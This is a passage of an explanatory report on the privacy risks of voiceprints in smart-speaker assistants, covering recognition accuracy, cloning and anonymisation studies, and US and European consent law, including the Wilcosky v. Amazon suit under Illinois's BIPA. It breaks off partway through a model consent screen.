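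Searching a large database requires far greater accuracy. If someone compared a recording of an unknown speaker with the voiceprints of the 1.18 million Illinois Alexa users who enrolled, a false match rate of 0.01% would produce about 118 false matches (1,180,000 × 0.0001). Even if the software also found the right speaker, he would be one of about 119 candidates. An assistant doesn't need such a search, because it only has to distinguish the people in one home. But a company with a central database could run one, and so could a thief who copied the database and obtained a compatible recogniser.

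Reducing the expected number of false matches to one would require a false match rate of about one in 1.18 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 3.5 million independent comparisons between different people with no errors. The largest of the three VoxCeleb1 test lists has only 579,818 pairs in total.

### Whether voices are unique

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that the word "voiceprint" wrongly likens a voice to a fingerprint, and that scientists should use it only in historical or critical discussion. They accept that speech contains information about who is speaking, but dispute that each person has a stable vocal pattern that nobody else shares.

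During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Laboratories studied whether spectrograms (pictures of sound) could identify enemy radio operators. Their classified report was cautious and listed many reasons why one person's speech varies. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, promoted a simpler method in which an examiner compared spectrograms of ten common words by eye. He reported 99.65% accuracy in tests where the right speaker was always among the candidates. Some courts accepted the method. Then a much larger study at Michigan State University, with 29 trained examiners and 34,996 comparisons, found about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations under conditions meant to resemble real cases. In 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution, and use of the method declined.

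The way a person speaks changes with stress, tiredness, illness, background noise, the listener, age and deliberate disguise. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted measurably between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Recordings of one person therefore cover a range of possible voices, and different people's ranges may overlap. A vocal feature is useful for recognition only if it differs much more between people than within one person.

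Yang and colleagues argue that modern embeddings still have this problem. An embedding's numbers depend on the network and its training data as well as on the speaker. Experiments they review found traces of the words, the recording channel and the length of the clip in embeddings designed to represent only the speaker. Errors rise when a person enrols in a normal voice and later shouts or whispers. Some people also remain hard to recognise even as average accuracy improves, so one member of a household may keep having trouble with a product that works well for everyone else.

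Other researchers disagree. The review lists more than a dozen recent papers that describe voices or vocal patterns as unique, including one by Singh and Raj (2025) that proposes a way to estimate the probability that two people have the same voice. A low estimate would support uniqueness, but it would depend on what counts as "the same" and on the recording conditions. The benchmark results don't settle the question either. An equal error rate of 0.35% is excellent, but a recogniser that relied on truly unique and stable patterns shouldn't do three times worse on people of the same gender and nationality.

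The argument about uniqueness is convincing, but voice data can still be harmful because identification depends on how many other people the speaker could be. Yang and colleagues recommend the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if two recordings come from the same person, divided by its probability if they come from different people. If both error rates are 1%, an accepted match has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. Suppose a remark in a kitchen came from one of five people, each equally likely. The odds that it was a particular person are 1 to 4 before the match and about 25 to 1 after it, a probability of 96%. If the speaker could be any of 1.18 million people, the same match raises the probability to only about 0.008%.

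Most people who misuse a recording of someone's home already know roughly who was there. A jealous partner, an employer or an investigator can narrow the candidates to a handful, so even imperfect voice recognition is enough to identify the speaker. The same imperfect match would be weak evidence in a criminal trial if the police had found the suspect by searching a large database. Biometric laws are worthwhile even if voices are not unique, because recognition that usually works is enough to cause harm.

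### What someone could do with the data

The most direct risk is that someone could link recordings of the same person. A person might use a voice assistant under their own name and also speak on an anonymous podcast. Anyone with both recordings can compute embeddings and compare them. When Borodin and colleagues tested searches on VoxCeleb1 with an earlier version of their model, the top result was of the right person 99.96% of the time. Some of those matches were probably easy, because several clips can come from one video. On a more varied set of 134,697 recordings, about 74% of the final model's top results were of the right person, and reordering the results raised this to 77%. The equal error rate does not capture this risk well, because someone searching for a person can check a short list of candidates by other means.

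Voice data also reveals traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) found that these could still be inferred after existing privacy filters had masked the speech. They describe hypothetical cases in which an insurer uses such traits and the frequency of someone's coughing to set premiums, or a burglar learns that a child or an elderly person is home alone. The evidence on health is less settled. Yang and colleagues cite studies that link respiratory infections and depression to changes in speech, but the patterns for depression differ between studies. Someone could be treated as depressed because of a cold or a bad microphone, and might never find out why.

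Cloning is a more immediate danger. A speech synthesiser can combine any text with a speaker embedding to imitate a voice, even when little audio of the person is available (*RoVo*, 2025). *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that clones made from very small samples easily got past commercial speaker verification. Fake-speech detectors did not help much, because they often failed on synthesis methods they had not been trained on. People are no more reliable. In a study cited by Yang and colleagues, listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

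A smart speaker's voice profile is not a security check, as Schönherr and colleagues warned. That matters little if the profile only selects a playlist, but a company should require something else, such as a code on the user's phone, before its assistant does anything valuable or hard to reverse, such as unlocking a door or approving a payment.

An exposed voice is also difficult to replace. A user can quickly change a stolen password, but enrolling again with the same recogniser will produce a voiceprint close to the old one, because the recogniser is designed to match recordings of the same person. Voices do change with age, and people can train themselves to speak with a different pitch and resonance, but doing so after every data breach would be impractical. Recordings already in circulation could still be used to clone the old voice.

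### A stolen embedding and a stolen recording

The consequences of a breach depend on which of the two the thief obtained.

| What the thief wants to do | With an embedding | With a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the person said | At most, find traces of the words | Listen to it |
| Recognise the person elsewhere | Needs the same recogniser, or a way to convert between recognisers | Can use any recogniser |
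| Infer sex or age | Often possible | Often possible |
| Fool a voice log-in | Needs a model that turns embeddings back into speech | Can replay it or clone the voice |
| Deceive a relative by telephone | Uncertain | Can clone the voice |

An embedding is less useful to a thief because its numbers have meaning only in relation to the network that produced them. If a company deletes its old voiceprints and moves to a new network, a stolen copy of an old voiceprint no longer directly matches the new ones. This protection is incomplete. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) reviews attacks that reconstruct biometric data from a stored template. One attack on a speaker recogniser used software that converts one voice into another. The attacker had to be able to run the target's network, but didn't need to see inside it.

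Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, also built a model that turns speaker embeddings into speech. They used it to produce audio that recognisers accepted as an enrolled person's voice, without any recording of that person. They measured success by the recogniser's score, so the result does not establish that the speech would convince someone who knows the victim. It still undermines the claim that voiceprints are harmless because they are "just numbers".

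A leaked recording is worse than a leaked voiceprint. It contains the speaker's words and background sound, perhaps including other people's voices, and anyone who has it can compute a new voiceprint with the best recogniser available at the time. A company that deletes voiceprints but keeps the audio therefore removes little of the risk.

### Experiments on what leaks

Speaker anonymisation alters speech so that the words stay intelligible but the speaker is harder to identify. A typical system separates what was said from the speaker's voice, replaces that voice with an invented one, and synthesises the sentence again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested five such systems, four from teams in a US intelligence research programme and one built as a baseline. All had to work in real time, as they would in a voice assistant.

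For the first benchmark in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025) cut conversations from 223 native speakers of American English into 2,983 segments containing at least 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech. They used three speaker recognisers to match altered segments with originals. The equal error rate was 3.6% to 4.4% before anonymisation and 29% to 51% afterwards, where 50% is no better than guessing.

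The researchers also ranked the original segments by their similarity to each altered one. With the weakest system, Voxlet, the top-ranked original came from the right person 12.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance, and the right person was among the top 50 results 45% of the time. The baseline put the right person first only 3% of the time, although its equal error rate was similar to Voxlet's, so a company that tested only the equal error rate would have missed this difference.

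Seo and colleagues conclude that every system leaked identity, but their data support this only weakly for the two best, Shadow and Phortress. For these systems, the right person ranked first 0.9% and 0.7% of the time, slightly above chance. But the right person was in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, well below the 21% expected by chance. The altered voices may all have resembled the same few originals, which would have pushed the right person out of the top 50.

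Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, used a publicly available classifier to infer sex and age group from the same 223 speakers' altered speech. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which for sex is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.50 (Phortress) to 0.72 (Voxlet) for sex, and from 0.51 to 0.59 for age. On this evidence, most of the systems hid both traits fairly well.

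A larger NIST study a year later, *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026), reached a less reassuring result. It tested each of the five systems on more than 22,000 segments, including English spoken by native speakers of Spanish and Hindi. It also measured how many errors speech recognisers made when transcribing the altered speech.

| System | Equal error rate, altered against original speech (50% is best) | Right person ranked first | AUC for sex (0.5 is best) | Word error rate |
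|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxlet | 28% | 23–27% | 0.86 | 24% |
| Rasp | 39% | 8% | 0.92 | 44% |
| Baseline | 40% | 4–6% | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Shadow | 45% | 3% | 0.96 | 37% |
| Phortress | 50% | 1–2% | 0.46 | 70% |

The classifier's AUC for sex on unaltered speech was 0.97, so Shadow hid speakers' identities quite well but barely hid their sex. Phortress hid both, but with a 70% word error rate, an assistant could hardly carry out a request. Phortress's word error rate was 57% to 62% for native English speakers, 75% for Hindi speakers and 82% for Spanish speakers. It would therefore make assistants least usable for people with foreign accents, for whom speech recognition may already be less accurate.

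The two studies report very different results for Shadow and Rasp, whose AUCs for sex were 0.54 and 0.51 in 2025 but 0.96 and 0.92 in 2026. The newer study used the same classifier and added speakers to what appear to be the same 223. Both systems also scored poorly overall on those 223, so the added speakers cannot fully explain the difference. The teams may have revised their systems between the studies, or the researchers may have run the classifier differently. A buyer should test the exact version on offer instead of relying on a published score.

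Features unrelated to recognising people can also leak voice data. Some smart speakers listen for breaking glass or a smoke alarm, and may send an embedding of the sound to a server instead of the audio. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027; released November 2026) tested four widely used networks of this kind on 100 two-second clips of five speakers. Given one clip from each person, a simple classifier identified the speaker of a new clip with 43% to 72% accuracy, depending on the network, against 20% by chance. It inferred gender with 73% to 100% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

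The percentages may not hold for other groups, because the experiment had only five speakers and the gender test may have used clips of the same people for training and testing. If so, the classifier could have learned their individual voices. The experiment still shows that discarding the audio is not enough to make a sound detector anonymous. A household of five could send data that helps tell its members apart even if none of them has ever enrolled a voice.

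### Protections and their costs

Storing voiceprints on the device prevents one breach from exposing millions of people. Twenty voiceprints in the *HyVox* format take up only 1,280 bytes, and deleting one does not require any change to the network. Local processing can also be accurate. The larger network in the household test also ran on a small chip, but it needed about two seconds and far more energy for each decision. The main drawback is that users must enrol on every device or copy their voiceprints between devices. Local storage also gives little protection against someone who controls the device. Hwang and colleagues assume that such a person can inspect its memory and read the recogniser's scores.

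Amazon keeps its voice models in the cloud. Encryption can protect them if an intruder copies the database, but not if the intruder also obtains the key. The recogniser also normally has to decrypt a voiceprint to use it.

A revocable template adds a secret that the company can change. In a simple version, the company applies a secret rotation R to each embedding x and stores only the result, Rx. It applies the same rotation to each new recording's embedding y before comparing the two. Rotation preserves angles, so cos(Rx, Ry) = cos(x, y) and accuracy is unchanged. After a breach, the company can reverse the old rotation and apply a new one without asking anyone to enrol again, and the stolen copy will no longer match.

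Each user needs a separate rotation, stored away from the database. If everyone shared one, a thief who had ordinary recordings of some of the people in the database and could run the recogniser could look for the rotation that best lines up their embeddings with the stolen ones. With 32 numbers in each embedding, a few dozen people might be enough. NIST's researchers used this kind of alignment, called Procrustes analysis, to compare original and anonymised voices. One-way transformations, which nobody can reverse, would be safer if the secret leaked, but they usually make the recogniser somewhat less accurate. Neither method protects against a cloned voice, because the recogniser transforms a convincing imitation in the same way as the real voice.

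A recogniser should also return as little information as possible. The attack by Hwang and colleagues relies on similarity scores, which some commercial services return to client apps. Returning only "accepted" or "rejected" and limiting the number of attempts slows such attacks, with little inconvenience to honest users.

Anonymisation has to happen on the device to keep the user's voice from the company. It would suit recordings kept to improve speech recognition, where nobody needs to know who spoke, better than live requests, where every misheard word is a failure. An assistant could recognise users by their natural voices only if it did so before altering the sound. A company that only needs to detect sounds such as coughs or alarms can discard more of the audio. FeatureSense sends only simple measurements of the sound, chosen to reveal little about the speaker. It reduced leakage of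 speaker traits by 60.6% compared with earlier methods, while correctly classifying 81% to 97% of sounds in three standard tests. It cannot handle spoken requests because it is designed to discard speech.

The simplest protection is not to enrol, which leaves no stored voiceprint to steal. The household loses personal playlists and calendars, and an ordinary Echo cannot recognise a child's voice and switch to its children's version. Anyone who obtains the household's recordings can still make a voiceprint from them, so people who decline enrolment for privacy also have reason to turn off the saving of audio.

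## Getting consent for a voiceprint

A household that wants an assistant to recognise its members has to let a company make voiceprints of them, and consent to being recorded does not cover that. Illinois has the most demanding American rules, set out in its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. The Act treats a voiceprint like a fingerprint or a scan of the retina, iris, hand or face. It also lets individuals sue, so many American disputes about voiceprints centre on Illinois law, even when the company is based elsewhere.

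### BIPA's requirements as a procedure

*The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a guide by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says that to collect biometric data, a company must have a public policy, give written notice and get a written release. These requirements and the Act's limits on what happens to the data after collection add up to seven steps for a company to follow.

1. Publish a written policy on how long the company keeps voiceprints and how it destroys them. It must destroy each one when it no longer needs it for the original purpose, and at the latest three years after the person's last interaction with the company.
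2. Tell the person in writing that the company is collecting or storing a voiceprint.
3. State in writing the specific purpose, and how long the company will keep and use the voiceprint.
4. Get a written release from the person, or from someone with legal authority to act for them, such as a child's parent.
5. Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the voiceprint. The Act makes no exception for people who agree to this.
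6. Disclose the voiceprint only with the person's consent, to complete a financial transaction they asked for, or when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
7. Protect it with reasonable care, and at least as well as the company's other confidential information.

A company has to finish the first four steps before the user reads out a sample phrase. If the assistant learns voices from everyday requests, the company needs the release before the learning starts. The notice must be in writing, so a speaker without a screen has to send the user to a phone to read it. The user might be able to sign the release with a recorded "yes", because since August 2024 the Act has accepted electronic signatures, which it defines broadly enough to include a sound.

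### Alexa's enrolment screen

*Wilcosky v. Amazon*, a suit that began in June 2019, concerns Voice ID, the feature that lets Alexa recognise people by their voices. On 6 November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois certified a class of everyone in the state for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014. Certification lets two of the plaintiffs sue on behalf of the whole class, but it does not decide whether Amazon broke the law.

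The screen in the Alexa app is headed "Set Up Voice ID" and explains that the feature "enables Alexa to learn your voice, recognize you when you speak" to any of the user's devices, and personalise the service. Text at the bottom asks the user to accept Alexa's terms and to permit the "creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". According to the plaintiffs, none of the prompts mentions a "voiceprint", a "biometric identifier" or "biometric information".

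| BIPA requirement | What the court's order shows about Voice ID |
|---|---|
| Public retention policy | Not among the claims in the certified case |
| Notice of collection | "Learn your voice" and "voice ID", but no "voiceprint" or "biometric" |
| Purpose | Recognising the speaker and personalising Alexa |
| Duration | None in the wording that the order quotes |
| Written release | One prompt covering both the terms of use and the voice ID |
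| No profit; limited disclosure | Amazon says its policy is not to share or sell the data; the plaintiffs plan to rely on its exchanges with developers of Alexa apps |

The purpose is the clearest part of the screen. The duration looks like the weakest, because users give permission for storage without being told how long it will last. Amazon could have stated its 18-month limit for unused voice models in one sentence. The linked terms may supply the missing details, but Jason Stebbins, one of the plaintiffs, said he had not realised that the blue text was a link.

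BIPA requires a company to inform people that it is collecting a biometric identifier. Amazon's omission of such terms is harder to judge, because it could reasonably reply that "learn your voice" is easier to understand. Amazon commissioned a survey in which about 87% of participants, after seeing its disclosures, believed that it collected a biometric voiceprint. It argued from this that the vast majority of the class had given informed consent. The plaintiffs answered that the survey measured what individuals thought, whereas the legal test is how a reasonable person would understand the screen.

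Even if the survey is accurate, 13% of respondents did not understand. If the same share applied to the 1.18 million Illinois users who enrolled, about 153,000 people would not have understood. The Act also makes the company responsible for informing users, so a user's correct guess is a poor substitute for a written notice.

Amazon's other main defence is that Voice ID creates no voiceprint. The public version of the order blacks out most of the reasons, including testimony from Alexa's scientists, so outsiders cannot assess them. Biometric Update's *Plaintiffs in Amazon voice biometric data privacy suit push back* reports that Amazon argued in an earlier motion to dismiss that recordings and transcripts are not voiceprints. That may be right, but it does not cover a stored model built to recognise a speaker. A defendant may argue both that it made no voiceprint and that its customers knew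 it was making one, though the survey is awkward evidence if the first argument is correct.

Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in a separate suit about training data, alleges that Amazon writes differently for business customers. According to the complaint, the documentation for two of Amazon's cloud services uses the word "voiceprint", and the terms for its biometric services name BIPA and require customers to comply with it. If so, Amazon knew how to write a more explicit notice. But these documents describe other products and don't show what Voice ID stores.

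### What the court left undecided

Judge Valderrama declined to rule on either defence. He held only that the answers would be the same for the whole class, because everyone who enrolled had seen the same disclosures. He also left open whether Amazon profited from the data or disclosed it. Amazon plans to argue in a motion for summary judgment that a voice ID is not a voiceprint.

Courts have also not settled whether people give up their rights by using Voice ID after they learn what it does. Michael Gunderson was already a plaintiff when he enrolled in October 2022, three years after the suit began. The judge removed him as a class representative because Amazon could arguably say he had known he was creating a voiceprint. Stebbins enrolled before the suit but never deleted his voice ID, and the judge let him stay. Federal judges in Illinois disagree about whether BIPA allows this defence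 at all. One rejected it outright in 2025, while another considered it in 2024 and found that the plaintiff had not known his specific rights.

Stebbins also testified that he would never have asked to teach Alexa his voice. Amazon then confronted him with a recording in which he told Alexa he wanted to do so. The judge accepted that this might hurt his credibility but did not think it would harm the class. A company that keeps audio may therefore be able to prove what a user said, but it would still need to prove what it told the user in writing beforehand.

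BIPA applies only when the events took place primarily and substantially in Illinois. Amazon argued that the court would need a small trial for each user, since people can enrol by phone from anywhere. The judge found that Amazon's records were good enough to locate users at this stage. Amazon won a separate suit over customer-service calls to the financial company John Hancock. Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* reports that the trial judge ruled for Amazon partly because nobody had stored voiceprints in Illinois. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 12 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer Calls* (2026). Storing voiceprints outside Illinois may help a company's defence, but it would be reckless to rely on that when designing a consent process.

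The two sides in *Wilcosky* tried and failed to settle in February 2026, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated). In March an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the certification. A second mediation was due on 29 October, with a report to the court by 5 November. It is unclear whether the mediation produced a settlement.

### What Amazon could owe

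BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. For 1.18 million people with one violation each, damages would total $1.18 billion if the violations were negligent and $5.9 billion if they were reckless or intentional.

The plaintiffs claim more violations than that, with two per person for enrolment and possibly a few more for each "World Rebuild", which happened to everyone in the class at the same time. The name suggests that Amazon regenerated all its voice models together. Judge Valderrama agreed that the violations would be easy to count, but did not decide how many there were.

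Violations could multiply in this way because the Illinois Supreme Court had interpreted the Act, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, to allow damages for every scan. Illinois changed the law on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly obtains the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of the consent requirement, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

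The amendment did not specify whether it applied to suits already under way. Federal trial judges had unanimously held that it did not, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Another law firm, Thompson Coburn, describes the earlier state and federal rulings as inconsistent. On 1 April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed three of the trial judges in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Under Illinois law, changes to people's rights and duties normally apply only to the future, while changes to how courts enforce them can apply to pending cases. The court put the amendment in the second group because it changed the damages available but not what counts as unlawful, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* explains.

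*Wilcosky* was pending in 2024 and is in a federal court that must follow the Seventh Circuit. The Illinois Supreme Court could still interpret the state's law differently, and federal courts would then have to follow that interpretation. Lawyers nevertheless expected the Seventh Circuit's ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

Lawyers also describe the new limit differently. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick) puts the most a plaintiff can recover in statutory damages at $5,000. *BIPA Game Changer* (Kogan and Eisen, 2026) describes the limit as one recovery per person for each type of violation. The difference matters here because the class alleges three types: collection without consent, profiting from the data and unlawful disclosure.

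| Method of counting | Violations per person | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recovery per person | 1 | $1.18 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Plaintiffs' count, enrolment only | 2 | $2.36 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Plaintiffs' count, with three further violations (an assumed number) | 5 | $5.9 billion | $29.5 billion |
| One recovery for each type of violation, if the class proved all three | 3 | $3.54 billion | $17.7 billion |

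After *Clay*, the second and third rows are unlikely to survive. A narrower argument for two recoveries might, because the amendment refers to the "same method of collection". Amazon can learn a voice from sample phrases or from ordinary conversation, and someone whose voice it learned both ways could argue that these are two methods.

Any award could be far lower than these totals. Amazon argues that damages under the Act are discretionary, and *Clay* strengthens that argument, according to Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026). Companies also usually settle for much less than the maximum. Meta, for example, resolved BIPA claims over Instagram for $68.5 million, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026). The number of people is approximate too. Amazon's figure of 1.18 million stops at June 2023 and is based on billing addresses, while the class has no end date and depends on where people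 were.

### Texas, Washington and newer state laws

Texas also lists voiceprints in its biometric law, but its consent rule is simpler. A company must inform people before it captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose and get their consent, which doesn't have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

That power has produced larger payments than most private suits. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle face recognition claims under this law. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle claims about voiceprints, face geometry, location tracking and private browsing. No published breakdown shows how much of that was for voiceprints. The attorney general had alleged in 2022 that Google collected voiceprints and face geometry through products including Google Assistant, Google Photos and the Nest Hub Max.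 Google admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that its consent process for Voice Match was unlawful.

Washington's 2017 biometric law is weaker. A company may add a voiceprint to a database for a commercial purpose if it gives notice, gets consent or offers a way to prevent later commercial use. The law's definition names voiceprints but excludes audio recordings and "data generated therefrom", even though an assistant normally makes a voiceprint from recorded speech. Virginia's general privacy law has the same wording. A company could argue that these exclusions remove most voiceprints from the law, but a regulator could reply that the word "voiceprint" would then mean almost nothing.

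Washington partly closed this gap with its My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024. The Act counts biometric data as health data, including voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a service the consumer requested. Consumers can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but they must prove an injury to business or property, a requirement that Alexa's account holders failed to meet in *Garner*.

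Colorado's biometric amendment, in force since July 2025, is closer to BIPA. It requires a written policy and consent, and a company generally may not refuse to serve someone who withholds consent unless it needs the biometric data to provide the service. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and most of them require consent for biometric data that identifies a person. Only some of these laws contain the exclusion for audio, so a company has to check each state's definition.

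| Law | Consent to a voiceprint | Latest time for deletion | Who can sue or penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | Written notice and written release | Three years after the last interaction, or sooner if the purpose ends | Individuals |
| Texas | Notice and consent in any form | One year after the purpose ends | Attorney general |
| Washington, 2017 law | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use | When no longer reasonably necessary | Attorney general |
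| Colorado | Notice and consent | 24 months after the last interaction, or sooner if the purpose ends | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| EU, GDPR | Normally explicit consent | When no longer necessary | Regulators and individuals |

One consent screen that meets the Illinois rules would satisfy most other states' rules. A company could instead write a separate screen for each state, but it would then need to know where every user is.

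### Explicit consent in Europe

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person, with a few exceptions. The one that suits a voice assistant is explicit consent. The company's contract with the account holder is not an exception, though it may justify processing a request to set a timer.

Consent counts only if the person has a real choice. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on voice assistants therefore call for an alternative to voice recognition, such as choosing a profile in an app. The company must present the request separately from other matters and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Alexa's Illinois prompt would be open to challenge in Europe because it combines the voice ID request with the terms of use, though Amazon may use different wording there.

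The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, provides a clear example of failed consent. In January 2017 it began asking callers to repeat the phrase "my voice is my password" so that it could recognise them on later calls. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, complained in 2018 that the system did not tell callers how to refuse. According to the group, a caller had to say "no" three times, and the system then announced that it would create the voiceprint next time.

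In May 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, gave the tax authority 28 days to delete every voiceprint for which it lacked explicit consent. The regulator found that the authority had not given callers enough information or a chance to give or withhold consent. The tax authority held voiceprints of about seven million people. It had begun asking for explicit consent in October 2018, but about five million people had not called since to confirm.

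Those callers had knowingly spoken a phrase about a voice password, so most of them probably had some idea of what was happening. A survey like Amazon's might have found that a large majority understood that the organisation was making a voiceprint, but that would not have shown that they were free to refuse. Callers could answer security questions instead, but the system did not offer that option clearly. Refusing was also harder for a taxpayer who needed to reach the tax office than it would be for someone choosing a playlist.

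The late request for consent did preserve the voiceprints of those who agreed. A company that finds a flaw in its consent screen should therefore ask existing users again and delete the voiceprint of anyone who does not answer.

### Recordings that could become voiceprints

All of this assumes that the user enrols. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user who had not enrolled, used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. She sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it took her voiceprint without the notice and release that BIPA requires. Her proposed class includes everyone in Illinois from whom Meta obtained "Digital Voice Data", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2024).

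Meta replied that it had only recordings of Delgado's voice and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case on that ground. According to Barnes & Thornburg, she held that the issue was whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, even if it never had. Delgado had offered evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through probabilistic matching systems. The judge also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment. Whether Meta can actually identify people from their recordings remains a disputed question of fact, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

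Meta then asked for permission to appeal immediately. It argued that a recording does not become biometric just because a company could turn it into something else but hasn't, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). Judge Illston denied the request in July.

Meta's objection is reasonable. BIPA lists voiceprints but not recordings, and anyone with a free speaker recogniser can make a voiceprint from a recording. Taken literally, a test based on whether a company can make voiceprints would cover almost every company that stores speech under customers' names. But a company that has both the recordings and the recogniser can make a voiceprint whenever it likes, and people would have no warning. The judge declined to define when a recording becomes a voiceprint, so a company that keeps Alexa-style histories cannot know whether its recordings count.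 By contrast, Article 9 of the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing, so storing an ordinary recording does not trigger it unless the company sets out to identify someone.

Another suit over Facebook users' voices may go differently. A California federal judge considering whether to dismiss it called Meta's terms of use and privacy terms "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. Even if such terms protect Meta against claims by its users, they would do little to protect a company that records people who never accepted them.

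### Comparing a guest's voice with stored voiceprints

When a guest asks a smart speaker to play music, the software has to compute an embedding of the guest's voice to determine that it doesn't match anyone in the household, even though the guest hasn't signed anything. Whether this counts as collecting the guest's biometric data is unsettled. According to Legal Newsline, the plaintiffs who sued Amazon in 2019 also objected in their original complaint to the recording of anyone nearby. However, the certified class includes only people for whom Amazon created a voiceprint.

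BIPA arguably requires a company to get a guest's consent, because the guest's embedding is the same kind of data as a member's stored voiceprint. The Act forbids a company to "capture" a biometric identifier without consent, so deleting the embedding a second later would not undo the violation. The Act also does not limit its protection to customers.

The best authority against this is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a case about faces. A man who had never used Facebook sued because friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook converted each face into numbers, which it called a face signature, and compared them with stored templates of users who had allowed this. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that BIPA can protect people who are not users, but ruled for Meta because the face signature could not identify him. Judge Illston considers *Zellmer* the controlling standard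 in Delgado's case, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). *Zellmer* does not bind the court in *Wilcosky*, which is in a different circuit.

Suppose a speaker compares a guest's voice with four family voiceprints on the device, finds no match and immediately discards the embedding. The company has learned only that the guest is not one of those four people, and *Zellmer* supports the company. Now suppose the company uploads the recording, saves it in the host's account, and holds millions of other customers' voiceprints on the same servers. If the guest has enrolled on a speaker at home, the company may be able to work out who he is, and Delgado's argument about capability becomes much stronger. If the assistant learns from ordinary conversation and mistakes the guest for a family member, the company may also store data from his voice under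 that family member's release.

Under American law, a brief comparison on the device is probably defensible, but the risk rises as the company keeps more data. European law is stricter. The software analyses the guest's voice to identify the speaker, which is difficult to distinguish from the purpose in Article 9, and a guest who says nothing about it has not explicitly consented. The Board's guidelines recommend that recognition start only when a user asks for it, instead of running on every voice the assistant hears. Few requests depend on who is speaking, so an assistant could usually skip the comparison.

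Similar disputes are arising over other products. In August 2026 a federal judge let claims about biometric voice data proceed against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes meetings that may include people who never agreed to be transcribed (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (Kimery, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that the retailer made voiceprints of people who telephoned it. *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action* (Levine, 2026) reports a similar complaint about doorbell cameras and the faces of passers-by. None of these suits has established that the company broke the law, but they make it unsafe to assume that only enrolled users can sue.

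### A model consent screen

The screen below is for an assistant that stores voiceprints on a company's servers. It should appear on the phone of the person whose voice the assistant will learn, separately from the terms of use and before that person reads any sample phrase. The account holder cannot complete it for another adult. The company should save the exact version of the screen with the name, date and time, since it may have to prove years later what the user saw. The time periods and product details are examples, and each promise must match what the software does.

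| Wording on the screen | Requirement |
|---|---|
| "May we make and store a voiceprint of your voice? A voiceprint is biometric data that can identify you." | BIPA: written notice of collection. Texas and Colorado: notice before collection |
| "We will use it only to tell who is speaking, so that we can play your music and read out your calendar." | BIPA and GDPR: specific purpose |
| "We will make it from six phrases that you read aloud, and delete those recordings when it is ready." | GDPR: collect no more than necessary |
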